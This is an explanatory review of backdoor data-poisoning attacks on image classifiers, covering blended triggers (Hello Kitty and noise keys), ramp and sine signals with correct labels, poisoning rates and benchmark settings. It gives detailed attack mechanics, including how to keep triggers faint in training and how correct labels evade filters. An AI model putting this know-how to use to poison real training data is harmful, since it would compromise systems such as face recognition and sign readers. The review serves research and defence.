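# Whole-image backdoor triggers in image classifiers: blended pictures, added signals and faint noise

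## What is a whole-image trigger, and how does it become a backdoor?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, truck or airplane. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their numerical weights from labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden rule that a network learns during training. It makes the network assign pictures with a particular alteration, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, the target class. The network still classifies pictures without the trigger as usual. A whole-image trigger is a faint alteration that covers the entire picture, such as another photograph laid over it at low opacity or a wave of slightly lighter and darker bands.

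Work on these backdoors began in 2017. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits two groups that published at about the same time. Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed those images' labels, an attack they called BadNets. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended the trigger into the picture instead.

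### One poisoned image, step by step

CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose an attacker wants triggered pictures to be classified as "airplane". The attacker mixes a faint pattern into a photograph of a truck and labels the result "airplane", though to a person it still looks like a truck. The attacker does the same to some more photographs of trucks, ships and dogs, using the same pattern and label each time, and slips them all into the training set.

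Whoever trains the network then does nothing out of the ordinary. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the total error on the labelled examples small. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split that total into a sum over the honest images and a sum over the poisoned ones:

Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f_θ(x̃ⱼ), t)

Here f_θ is the network, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, y is the true label, x̃ is a poisoned image and t is the target class. The left-hand sum is lower when the network answers "truck" for a truck, and the right-hand sum is lower when it answers "airplane" for a truck with the pattern. The network can lower both sums only by responding to the pattern, unless it memorises the poisoned images one by one. *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019)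 points out that only the pattern separates images that look alike but carry different labels.

Once the network is in use, the attacker applies the same pattern to a new photograph, this time of a dog, and submits it. The network classifies the photograph as "airplane", although it classifies the same photograph as "dog" without the pattern.

A much simpler classifier shows how so faint a change can outweigh the dog in a picture. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. Adding the same pattern v to any picture therefore moves its score by the same amount, w·v. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 values (1,024 pixels in three colours) on a scale of 0 to 255. If the attacker moves each value by 2 in the direction that its weight favours, and the weights are equal in size, the score shifts about as far as it would if eight pixels turned from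 black to white. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed linear classifiers like this one on poisoned data and found that the match between the trigger and the learned weights controls how often the attack works. Deep networks are more complicated, but they too start from weighted sums of pixels.

### How researchers score an attack

Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure the outcome of the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the backdoored network classifies correctly. It has to stay close to the accuracy of an unpoisoned network, or a routine test would expose the problem. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class.

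Researchers compute the success rate in different ways. Guo and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class, since an airplane classified as "airplane" doesn't show that the trigger worked. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give a formula without that exclusion, so a good network with no backdoor would score about 10% on ten classes of equal size. When an attacker wants the trigger to work only on certain source classes, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, count only test images from those classes.

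In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18, a common mid-sized network, on four image collections, with either a patch or a blended pattern in some of the images. Their results give an idea of typical figures. On CIFAR-10, the unpoisoned network was right 94.7% of the time. With the blended pattern in 5% of the training images, clean accuracy was 94.3% and the attack success rate was 99.8%. With the pattern in only 0.3% of them, about 150 pictures, the attack still succeeded 94.8% of the time. At that low rate, the patch succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and beat the blended pattern by roughly 10 to 13 points on the other three collections. Clean accuracy was almost no sign of a backdoor, since it fell by less than one point in every poisoned network and rose slightly in several.

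Seddik and Seddik (2026) give some theoretical support for that last result in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They proved for a simplified two-class problem that the effect on clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so halving the number of poisoned images cuts the effect to about a quarter.

### False labels and true ones

The truck labelled "airplane" is an example of dirty-label poisoning, which Guo and colleagues call "corrupted-label". Anyone who compares the picture with its label can see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the pattern only to real airplanes and leaves their labels unchanged, so the labels are still correct.

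The drawback is that the network has less reason to learn the pattern. It can already recognize an airplane by its wings, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Checkerboard* that the trigger has to compete with such ordinary features. According to Barni and colleagues, the attacker wants the network to treat the pattern as sufficient for the target class but not necessary. If too few airplanes carry the pattern, the network doesn't learn it, but if too many do, the network relies on it instead of learning what an airplane looks like, and accuracy on clean images falls. NIST notes that clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned images but considers them more realistic, because the person who supplies an image often doesn't label it.

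Clean-label poisoning also makes the poisoning rate, the share of training images that carry the trigger, easy to misread. Guo and colleagues define one rate for the whole training set and another for a single class. In one clean-label experiment, Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 images of IN-100, a collection with a hundred classes. Those images made up 0.4% of the whole set but roughly 40% of the target class, if the classes are about equal in size. For dirty-label poisoning, the whole-set rate is the natural one, since the poisoned images can come from any class.

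### Patches and whole-image patterns

A whole-image trigger changes most or all of an image's pixels a little, whereas a patch changes a few pixels a lot. Xiang and colleagues call these "global" and "local" patterns, respectively. The energy of a global pattern, meaning the sum of the squared pixel changes, is very small.

*L-RED* (2020), a paper on detecting backdoors, tests a global and a local pattern on CIFAR-10. The global pattern changes one pixel in every two-by-two block by 2 steps out of 255 in all three colours, which alters 768 values by a total of 1,536 steps. The local pattern changes four pixels by 50 steps in a single colour, which alters four values by a total of 200 steps. The global trigger is therefore larger by total change but far smaller by largest single change, 2 steps against 50. Tajalli and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they measured patches. A small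 patch was a slight change by some of their measures but a severe one by a measure based on the largest change.

A global pattern does not have to change every pixel, but it has no single location, so there is no suspicious spot for a defender to find.

### Blending and adding

There are two common ways to put a fixed pattern on a whole picture. Blending takes a second image of the same size, which Chen and colleagues call the key pattern k, and mixes it with the original x at a blend ratio λ between 0 and 1:

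x′ = λk + (1−λ)x

The key pattern can be any image, from a cartoon to random noise. Adding takes a signal v and puts it on top of the original:

x′ = clip(x + v)

The clipping step sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit, 0 or 255. Blending doesn't need clipping because a weighted average of two valid pixel values is also valid.

The two formulas are closer than they look. Rearranging the first gives

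λk + (1−λ)x = x + λ(k−x)

so blending is also an addition, and what it adds is λ(k−x). This quantity contains x, which means that the change differs from picture to picture. Take λ = 0.1 and a point where the key pattern has the value 50. Where the original has 200, blending gives 185, a drop of 15. Where it has 20, blending gives 23, a rise of 3, and where it has 50 already, nothing happens. An added signal of 10 turns the same three values into 210, 30 and 60. Its change depends on the picture only near the ends of the scale, where clipping cuts it short: 250 becomes 255 and not 260.

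Blending is equivalent to fading the original picture to a fraction 1−λ of its strength and then adding the fixed signal λk. Fading brings all blended pictures slightly closer together, because it multiplies the difference between any two of them by 1−λ. Adding the signal without clipping leaves those differences unchanged. On a black background, blending simply adds λk. No value can change by more than 255λ, and it changes that much only where one picture is black and the other is white.

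A patch fits into the same scheme. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, write the blend with a mask m, which is 1 where the trigger applies and 0 elsewhere:

x′ = (1−λm)x + λmk

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. A mask of ones everywhere and a small λ give the whole-image blend. A mask with a few ones and λ = 1 gives an opaque patch.

Each of these triggers uses the same pattern, k or v, from one picture to the next. In the triggers that *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) lists as dynamic, the pattern instead depends on the picture that receives it.

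### What the attacker can do

The usual attacker in this literature supplies some of the training data but does not control the training. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the design of the network nor the rest of the training set, and adds a small number of images to that set. They have in mind an insider or an intruder in a company's data-collection team. Wang and colleagues call someone with these powers a "basic attacker". Clean-label attacks require slightly more access, because the attacker has to obtain and alter images from the target class. Guo and colleagues contrast this with full control, where the victim outsources all the training to the attacker, who can then change the training procedure as well as the data.

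Fixed patterns suit an attacker who can alter only the training data. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) argues that they remain the realistic threat from an insider, because triggers tailored to each picture generally require changes to the training algorithm. Tailored triggers better suit an attacker who publishes trained networks for others to download.

Access at test time is harder to get. An attacker can wear a patch, such as a pair of glasses, in front of a camera, but a whole-image trigger has to alter every part of the picture, which Chen and colleagues concede may not be feasible in the physical world. In practice the attacker needs to submit an image file or tamper with the picture between the camera and the classifier.

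The attacker also chooses two strengths for the pattern, the training strength and the test strength. A faint pattern is safer in training because someone may look through the training set, but a stronger one may be safe enough at test time. Both Chen and colleagues and Barni and colleagues let the two values differ.

### Notation

We write λ for the blend ratio and Δ for the amplitude of an added signal, which is the largest value it reaches on the 0 to 255 scale. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any one pixel value may change, written as a fraction such as 8/255. The poisoning rate is p, and we always state whether it refers to the whole training set or to one class.

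The original papers use inconsistent notation, and α is the most confusing symbol. Chen and colleagues use α = 0.2 to mean a key pattern at 20% opacity. Barni and colleagues use it to mean that one in five images of the target class carries the signal, and Guo and colleagues that one in five images in the whole training set does. Papers that use α for strength also measure it on different scales.

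| Work | What α stands for | Symbol for the poisoned share or number |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | blend ratio | n, number of images |
| Wang and colleagues | blend ratio | |
| Barni and colleagues | poisoned share of the target class | α itself |
| Guo and colleagues | poisoned share of the whole set | α itself; β for one class |
| Yang and colleagues | strength of an added pattern, as the largest change to any pixel value | m, number of images |
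| Flynn and colleagues | strength of an added pattern in training, as the overall length of the change | φ, share of the whole set |
| Seddik and Seddik | strength of an added pattern, as the overall length of the change | π, share of one class |

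## How does blending one picture into others work?

Chen and colleagues call their blending method Blended Injection. It applies the mixing formula λk + (1−λ)x to one pixel value at a time. Suppose the blend ratio λ is 0.2, the original photograph has the value 200 at some point, and the key has the value 40 there. The new value is

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 200 = 168

so the point moves one fifth of the way from the photograph to the key. At λ = 0.5 it would move halfway, to 120. At λ = 0.02 it would move to 196.8, which becomes 197 in an ordinary image file because such files hold only whole numbers. Rounding also wipes out part of the key at this low ratio: wherever the two pictures differ by less than 25 steps, nothing changes.

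Chen and colleagues tried two keys: a picture of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty, and an image of random noise in which each pixel value was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255. The attacker generates the noise once and blends the same noise image into every picture, since fresh noise each time would give the network no fixed pattern to learn.

### The face-recognition experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a system that recognizes people from photographs, which an intruder might want to fool to enter a building. They used YouTube Aligned Face, a collection of video frames labelled with the name of the person shown. After dropping everyone with fewer than 100 images, they had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They split these into a training set, a test set with ten images of each person, and a separate set of photographs for the attacker, who has no access to the victim's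 training data.

They chose a target person at random, blended the key into photographs from the attacker's stock, and relabelled them with the target's name. Then they trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, from scratch on images of 47 by 55 pixels. Without poisoning, it classified 97.83% of the test images correctly. To measure the attack, they blended the key into all the clean face images and counted how many the network classified as the target. A prediction counted only if its probability was above 0.85, which is stricter than accepting whichever class scores highest.

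| Key and training λ | Measure | 115 poisoned images | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | Success at test λ = 0.1 | 37.26% | 48.03% | 92.96% | 94.01% |
| | Success at test λ = 0.2 | 83.00% | 91.79% | 99.89% | 99.92% |
| | Clean accuracy | 97.26% | 97.19% | 97.13% | 95.59% |
| Hello Kitty, 0.05 | Success at test λ = 0.1 | 24.20% | 58.67% | 83.69% | 94.19% |
| | Success at test λ = 0.2 | 75.44% | 95.70% | 99.61% | 99.99% |
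| | Clean accuracy | 97.73% | 97.62% | 97.61% | 97.22% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | Success at test λ = 0.1 | 3.38% | 8.69% | 27.96% | 44.90% |
| | Success at test λ = 0.2 | 38.48% | 53.77% | 85.92% | 95.63% |
| | Success at test λ = 0.5 | 68.88% | 96.74% | 99.87% | 100% |
| | Clean accuracy | 97.81% | 97.59% | 97.49% | 96.91% |
| Random noise, 0.2 | Success at test λ = 0.1 | 1.83% | 5.06% | 6.80% | 14.17% |
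| | Success at test λ = 0.2 | 53.74% | 74.70% | 75.02% | 93.15% |
| | Success at test λ = 0.5 | 97.43% | 99.92% | 99.97% | 100% |
| | Clean accuracy | 97.82% | 97.90% | 97.73% | 97.72% |

The share of poisoned images depends on which total is used. The smallest number, 115, is about 0.02% of the 600,000 images. But each pass of training used only 115,470 images, 90 of each person, and the four numbers in the table are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that. The average person had about 470 images, so the largest number, 1,154, is more than twice the number of genuine pictures of a typical target. Chen and colleagues argue that counting the images under each name would still not expose the target, because the counts were already very uneven.

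With the cartoon as the key, 115 training photographs blended at λ = 0.02 were enough for the attack to succeed on 83.00% of test images blended at λ = 0.2. The blending changed each pixel value in those training photographs by at most about 5 steps out of 255.

The random key needed much more. With 115 photographs blended at λ = 0.2, it succeeded 53.74% of the time at the same test strength and reached 97.43% only at a test λ of 0.5. Chen and colleagues write in their summary that 115 poisoned images give the random key a success rate of over 97%, and that this key is hard to notice at λ = 0.2. Both statements are true, but the second describes the training photographs, which are one-fifth noise. The test pictures that succeed 97% of the time are half noise, with some values shifted by up to 128 steps, so an attacker could submit them only where nobody looks at the input.

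The backdoor responded to one particular key, not to blending in general. When Chen and colleagues blended in a different image, the network never classified the result as the target, even without the 0.85 threshold. It always classified the key as the target when they submitted it alone, with no face behind it.

Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned network's in every run but one. In that run, which used 1,154 photographs blended with a cartoon at λ = 0.02, accuracy fell to 95.59%. With the same number of photographs at λ = 0.05, it was 97.22%. A likely reason is that a photograph containing only 2% cartoon is almost an ordinary photograph with the wrong label, so the network learns to misclassify some ordinary photographs as well as to recognize the trigger.

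### Weaker in training, stronger at test

For any given training data, raising the test strength always helped the attacker, except where success had already reached its ceiling. A stronger blend in training did not help as reliably. When the two training ratios were compared using the same key, test strength and number of poisoned images, the weaker ratio did better in 10 of the 20 pairs.

For the cartoon, the better training ratio alternated as the number of poisoned images rose. At test λ = 0.2, the weaker training blend did better with 115 poisoned images (83.00% against 75.44%) and with 577, but did worse with 230 and 1,154. These reversals look like chance differences between training runs, and the published table has no error ranges to rule that out.

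The trend is clearer with the random key. At test λ = 0.1, training at 0.1 beat training at 0.2 for all four numbers of images, by 44.90% to 14.17% in the last case. At test λ = 0.5, training at 0.2 did better three times and tied once. A network that has learned a strong trigger apparently responds poorly to a trigger half as strong. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found this effect for several other kinds of trigger.

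Chen and colleagues blended pictures of glasses into training faces at λ = 0.2, then used the glasses at full strength at test time, when they could pass for an ordinary accessory. Medium-sized purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90% with 57 poisoned images, while medium-sized black-framed reading glasses gave only 22.13% with twice as many. The team suspects that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they alter a larger area of the face. If so, a key that covers the whole picture has the same advantage.

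### Why the cartoon is easier to learn and easier to see

At test λ = 0.1 and 0.2, the cartoon worked better than the noise for every number of poisoned images, even though it was blended into the training images at most half as strongly. The difference probably comes from how neighbouring pixels change.

A flat white area of the cartoon shifts a block of pixels in the same direction. Over skin with a value of 150, at λ = 0.2, it adds 21 steps to every pixel and so to the block's average. Noise at the same ratio pushes some pixels up and others down, so it scatters single pixels by about 15 steps (the standard deviation) but the average of a four-by-four block by only about 4. Image networks such as DeepID repeatedly merge the values of neighbouring pixels, which preserves much of the cartoon and cancels much of the noise. They also apply the same small filters across the picture. An outline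 or a flat area can activate one filter in many places, while the pattern in a noise image differs from place to place.

People also easily pick out outlines and familiar shapes, whereas fine noise can look like the grain of a cheap camera. Chen and colleagues compared the two keys at λ = 0.2 and judged from example images that Hello Kitty was clearly visible "as a watermark", while the noise was hard to notice. Other researchers later ran tests with human participants.

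The background also affects how visible the blended cartoon is. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) compares blended photographs using a score for how much the blend disturbs the edges in a picture. Hello Kitty was easy to find against a plain background, such as an all-white area, and much harder to see against a complex one. The cartoon's outlines are the only edges in a white area, but they would be a few faint edges among thousands in a photograph of foliage.

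The comparison at λ = 0.2 doesn't show that noise is the safer key for an attacker, because an attacker can use a different ratio for each key. In the face experiment, the cartoon worked at a training λ of 0.02 to 0.05, where it can change a value by at most 5 to 13 steps. The experiment used noise at 0.1 to 0.2, where the limit is 26 to 51 steps. A fair comparison would test whether people notice a cartoon at 2% sooner than noise at 20%.

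### When the network already knows faces

Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities. They kept its first 37 layers unchanged and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned data. This setup represents a defender who has plenty of clean pictures and lets untrusted ones influence only the last layer. The images were also larger, at 224 by 224 pixels.

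Here the random key needed 11 poisoned images for a success rate of 99.86%, while the cartoon needed 1,154 for 92.70%. The cartoon had a training λ of 0.05 and a test λ of 0.2, while the random key had 0.2 and 0.5, so this apparent reversal of the earlier result is not a like-for-like comparison.

The DeepID table contains the same pairs of settings. At these strengths, the cartoon needed 230 poisoned images to pass 90%, while the noise passed it with 115, the smallest number in the table. The pretrained network widened this gap. With it, the cartoon needed about five times as many poisoned images as with DeepID, and the noise needed at most a tenth as many.

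A plausible reason is that the new last layer receives only the output of the fixed layers. Those layers had learned to tell faces apart under varied lighting and backgrounds, so a faint cartoon may leave little trace in their output. Strong noise may instead produce an output unlike that of any real face, which a single layer can learn to recognize from a handful of examples. Whatever the cause, clean pretraining protected against the cartoon key but helped the attack with the noise key, so a defender who tested only the cartoon would have been wrongly confident in that protection.

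### How the method became a benchmark

Researchers who propose a new defence usually test it on a set of well-known attacks, which nearly always include blending, under the name "Blended" or "Blend". Many take the blending attack from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attack and defence programs. Wu, Chen and colleagues list the attack's settings in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (2022). The key is Hello Kitty, λ is 0.2, and the aim is for the model to classify every triggered picture as class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 runs for 100 passes through the data. The poisoning rate is 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set.

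The benchmark's attack is much heavier than the original. In the face experiment, the cartoon's training λ never exceeded 0.05, a quarter of the benchmark's value. At the 10% rate, the benchmark puts 5,000 poisoned pictures into CIFAR-10. Its settings also give only one value of λ, so the trigger can't be faint in training and strong at test, although BackdoorBench's *attack.Blended* documentation describes separate ratios for the two stages. A defence that passes the standard test has therefore been tested against a stronger and more frequent training signal than the one Chen and colleagues designed to escape notice.

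Researchers disagree about whether the benchmark trigger is visible. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) class the attack as invisible in the extended edition of *BackdoorBench*, although it uses the same key and ratio that looked like a watermark in 2017. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) calls its own blended trigger, whose largest pixel change is at least 40 out of 255, "not imperceptible".

In the extended edition, Wu and colleagues also tracked the training error on poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images separately. In most cases, it fell much faster on the poisoned images. The gap grew with both λ and the poisoning rate. Their explanation is that all the poisoned images push the network towards a single class, so their corrections to its weights point in largely the same direction, whereas clean images push it towards ten different classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poisoned images' corrections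 still align, but there are too few of them to dominate training.

The name "Blended" doesn't guarantee the standard settings, or even a whole-image trigger:

- *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) uses λ = 0.1, with Hello Kitty on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of traffic signs, but random noise on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.
- *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* uses ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at a 10% poisoning rate, and some of its keys are small patches of three by three pixels.
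- *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) blends only a three-by-three white patch, at λ = 0.2, following the defaults of BackdoorBox, another widely used toolkit.

A result for the patch says little about the whole-image version, because the patch covers nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture.

### Recent results

The method is still in regular use. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (November 2026) included it among the twelve attacks they used to test a new detector. They poisoned 1% of the whole training set and kept only attacks with a success rate above 80%, which blending achieved on all three of their image collections.

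Tajalli and colleagues tested blending on four image collections. With 5% of the whole training set poisoned, it succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on all of them. With 0.3% poisoned, it succeeded 94.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, 88.6% on CIFAR-100, 84.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 73.5% on Imagenette, a ten-class collection of larger photographs. Part of the difference between collections may come from their sizes. Imagenette has far fewer training pictures than CIFAR-10, so 0.3% of it is far fewer poisoned examples.

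The attack also works on newer kinds of model, such as CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Users can adapt CLIP to a new task without changing the model itself, by training a short string of numbers that goes in alongside the class names. *CLIP-Inspector* reports that poisoning this small step was enough to plant the backdoor. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the blended trigger succeeded 99.54% of the time for classes that appeared in the training step and 98.25% for classes that did not.

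At the other extreme, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, looked for the point at which the benchmark attack stops working. They had wanted a nearly clean network for comparison and assumed that 10 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 would do no harm, but with the blended trigger they produced a success rate of 13.4%. A network trained without the trigger misclassified 2.6% of the blended pictures as the target class, so most of the 13.4% came from a real, if weak, backdoor. Three poisoned images gave 5.8%, and one had no measurable effect.

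In the same test, ten images with a small patch had almost no effect. The success rate was 0.86%, compared with 0.77% for a network that had never seen the patch. Tajalli and colleagues found that the patch did better than blending at about 150 images. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch may have little effect with few images because training programs routinely alter pictures at random to make the network more robust, and a very small patch may not survive those changes well.

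## How do ramp and sine signals work without false labels?

Barni and colleagues introduced the best-known attack that adds a signal and keeps every label correct, which other researchers usually call SIG. The attacker adds the same faint ramp or sine wave to some training images of the target class and, at test time, to images from any other class.

### Why false labels give an attack away

True labels help the attacker because a trainer can find a falsely labelled image even if its trigger is too faint to notice. The trainer doesn't have to look at every image, because a classifier can first pick out those that don't seem to fit their labels.

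*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested this kind of filter. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, in which 100 images carried a small corner pattern and a label the attacker had chosen. About 20 of the 300 images that fitted their labels worst were poisoned, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The filter missed most of the poisoned images, but finding 20 wrongly labelled images with the same corner pattern would give a trainer good reason to search for the rest.

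A second advantage, according to Barni and colleagues, is that the attacker poisons only the target class and can decide at test time which other classes to attack. This is an advantage over attacks that relabel images from one particular source class, but not over Blended Injection, whose key worked on the whole set of test faces.

### Why true labels make the signal harder to learn

When the labels are true, training does less to make the network learn the signal. The usual training error for one image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Training on that image pushes the class's score up with a strength proportional to 1−p. If the network already gives "airplane" a probability of 0.98 for a real airplane with a faint wave across it, 1−p is only 0.02. If it gives "airplane" a probability of 0.02 for a truck falsely labelled "airplane", 1−p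 is 0.98, so the push is 49 times as strong. Once the network can recognize airplanes, it therefore learns little about the signal from correctly labelled images.

Experiments with other triggers show that backdoors are harder to plant when the poisoned images have true labels. When Turner and colleagues put their corner pattern only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. *Narcissus* (2022) compared true and false labels using both a patch and a blended picture. With the same number of poisoned images (25 for CIFAR-10), the success rate was more than 76% lower when the labels were true.

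One way around the problem is to poison the entire class. A later overview by Guo and two inventors of the ramp and sine attack describes a 2018 attack by Alberti and colleagues that changed a single pixel in every image of the target class. The network learned to identify the class only when that pixel was changed, so it failed to recognize unaltered images.

SIG has to make the signal sufficient for the target class t without making it necessary. The network f must satisfy f(x+v) = t for a picture x from another class, but also f(x) = t for an ordinary picture of class t. Leaving most of the target class clean meets the second condition, and the first then depends on the signal being easy to learn. Turner and colleagues instead distorted the poisoned images slightly, which made their contents hard for the network to recognize and the trigger more useful for classifying them.

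### The three signals

In the formulas below, j is a pixel's column, counted from the left, and m is the number of columns. Every row of the picture receives the same values, so the signal appears as vertical bands or as a gradual change from left to right.

| Signal | Value added in column j |
|---|---|
| Ramp | jΔ/m |
| Triangle | jΔ/m in the left half, (m−j)Δ/m in the right half |
| Sine | Δ sin(2πjf/m) |

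The ramp rises steadily from almost zero at the left edge to Δ at the right edge. With Δ = 30 on a digit image 28 pixels wide, each column is about 1 step brighter than the one before. The triangle rises and then falls, and by this formula it peaks at only Δ/2. The slides from the team's conference talk swap the two halves, which gives a V shape that is brightest at the edges.

The sine has f full waves across the picture. For Δ = 20, f = 6 and a row of 32 pixels, the angle grows by 67.5 degrees per column, and the first four values are

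20 sin 67.5° = 18.5, 20 sin 135° = 14.1, 20 sin 202.5° = −7.7, 20 sin 270° = −20

so a row in which every pixel has the value 100 would begin 118, 114, 92, 80 after rounding. A full wave takes 5⅓ pixels. In a color picture, the same values go onto all three color channels, which makes the bands lighter and darker without tinting them.

Barni and colleagues chose the signal to suit the images. The handwritten digits in their MNIST images are pale strokes on a nearly uniform dark background. A slow ramp turns this background into a gentle gradient, which people hardly notice but the network can easily detect because the background contains almost nothing else. A sine would be a poor choice for these images because clipping would remove its negative half on the black background and leave a row of bright stripes.

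The team found in tests that the network had trouble detecting a ramp in photographs of traffic signs, which have texture, shadows and uneven lighting. This is partly because a ramp with Δ = 20 changes by only 0.6 from one column to the next on a 32-pixel row, and ordinary variation easily hides such a small change. The sine changes by up to 22, so the network's small filters can respond to it almost anywhere in the picture, but people can also see it more easily.

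### Results on digits

MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. The team trained a small convolutional network that reached 99% accuracy without poisoning. They used a ramp with a training amplitude of 30 and varied the target digit, the share of that digit's training images that carried the ramp, and the test amplitude. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the nine non-target digits.

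| Target digit | Share of the digit's images poisoned | Test Δ = 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 77 | 83 | 91 | 93 |
| | 30% | 71 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| | 40% | 85 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| 4 | 20% | 23 | 27 | 34 | 44 |
| | 30% | 67 | 75 | 86 | 90 |
| | 40% | 69 | 77 | 88 | 92 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| | 30% | 49 | 61 | 77 | 87 |
| | 40% | 70 | 77 | 86 | 90 |
| 9 | 20% | 67 | 75 | 86 | 89 |
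| | 30% | 73 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| | 40% | 91 | 95 | 99 | 99 |

The choice of target digit mattered most at the lowest share of poisoned images. With 20% of the class poisoned and the same signal amplitude in training and test, the attack succeeded 77% of the time for the digit 2 but 23% for the digit 4. At 40%, the range narrowed to between 69% and 91%. Below 20%, success fell off quickly. The team doesn't explain why some digits are harder targets.

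A stronger test signal raised the success rate in every row until it reached 99%, but it did not make up for a lack of poisoned images. With 20% of the 4s poisoned, a test amplitude of 80 gave only 44% success. Poisoning more images usually helped, but for the digit 2, success was slightly lower with 30% poisoned than with 20% at every test amplitude. The four figures in a row come from the same trained network, so this may reflect one unlucky training run.

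Clean accuracy stayed above 97% throughout, so the network still recognized digits without the ramp, even when 40% of the target digit's training images had contained it.

Barni and colleagues compare these shares with the 1% to 4% that an earlier attack with false labels required, and conclude that an attack with true labels must poison about ten times as large a share. The comparison depends on what the percentages are shares of. Poisoning 20% to 40% of one digit's images means altering 1,200 to 2,400 images, or about 2% to 4% of the whole training set. If the earlier figure also refers to the whole set, the two attacks altered similar shares. True labels still seem to require more poisoning than the blended trigger with false labels, which worked well on CIFAR-10 with only 0.3% of the whole set poisoned, although that test used a different network and different pictures.

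### Results on traffic signs

For the second experiment, the team used the 16 most common classes from GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images, with about 1,000 training images per class at 32 by 32 pixels. LeNet-5, an early network with few layers, was about 98% accurate without poisoning. The team added the sine, with f = 6 and a training amplitude of 20, to about 200 images, or 20% of the target class.

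| Target sign | Test Δ = 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 | 73 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Another speed limit | 39 | 62 | 76 | 87 |
| A prohibition sign | 52 | 71 | 83 | 93 |
| A danger sign | 26 | 48 | 60 | 78 |

These percentages average only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so they can't be compared with those for digits. Each case had 15 classes to attack, and the results for the other eight are missing. None of the eight can have a higher rate than the seven, but any of them could be close to zero. A reported 83% could therefore mean anything from 39% to 83% over all 15 classes.

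The selection probably matters most when the target is a speed limit. Six of the 16 classes are speed limits, and the team reports that these were generally easier to attack when the target was the 50 sign. A "30" sign differs from a "50" only in a digit, so a signal has to do less to turn it into a "50" than to turn a blue arrow into a speed limit.

Even among the favorable seven, three of the four targets needed a test signal two or three times as strong as the training signal to reach 75%. Poisoning a larger share of the class hardly helped, although it had with digits. Barni and colleagues think the network learns the wave but gives it too little weight to outweigh the sign itself unless the wave is strong. In their talk, they said the attack is less effective here than on MNIST.

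They also acknowledge that the sine is not completely invisible, even at the training amplitude of 20. A higher training amplitude would make the attack more effective but easier to see. They left the search for a better signal to later work. Two years later, Guo and colleagues described both the ramp and the sine as "pretty strong" patterns in their overview, but also called them nearly invisible in its example pictures.

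### Two targets at once

An attacker can also plant two backdoors in one network, with a different signal for each target class. On MNIST, the team used the ramp for the digit 5 and the triangle for the digit 9, both with an amplitude of 30 in training and testing. The paper lists the poisoned share as 30% in one place and 40% in another, and the slides list it as 40%. Both signals usually made the network predict the intended digit, but it sometimes confused the two targets when the signal was a ramp. Judging by the formulas, this may be because the triangle is identical to the ramp over half of the picture, whichever version of the triangle the team used.

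On traffic signs, the two signals were sines with different frequencies. The six-wave signal targeted the 50 sign and the three-wave signal targeted the prohibition sign. At a test amplitude of 60, they succeeded 90% and 67% of the time, again on the seven easiest classes. The prohibition sign had reached 93% when it was the only target and its signal had six waves. The drop to 67% could come from the wider bands of the three-wave signal or from competition between the two backdoors, since the experiment changed both.

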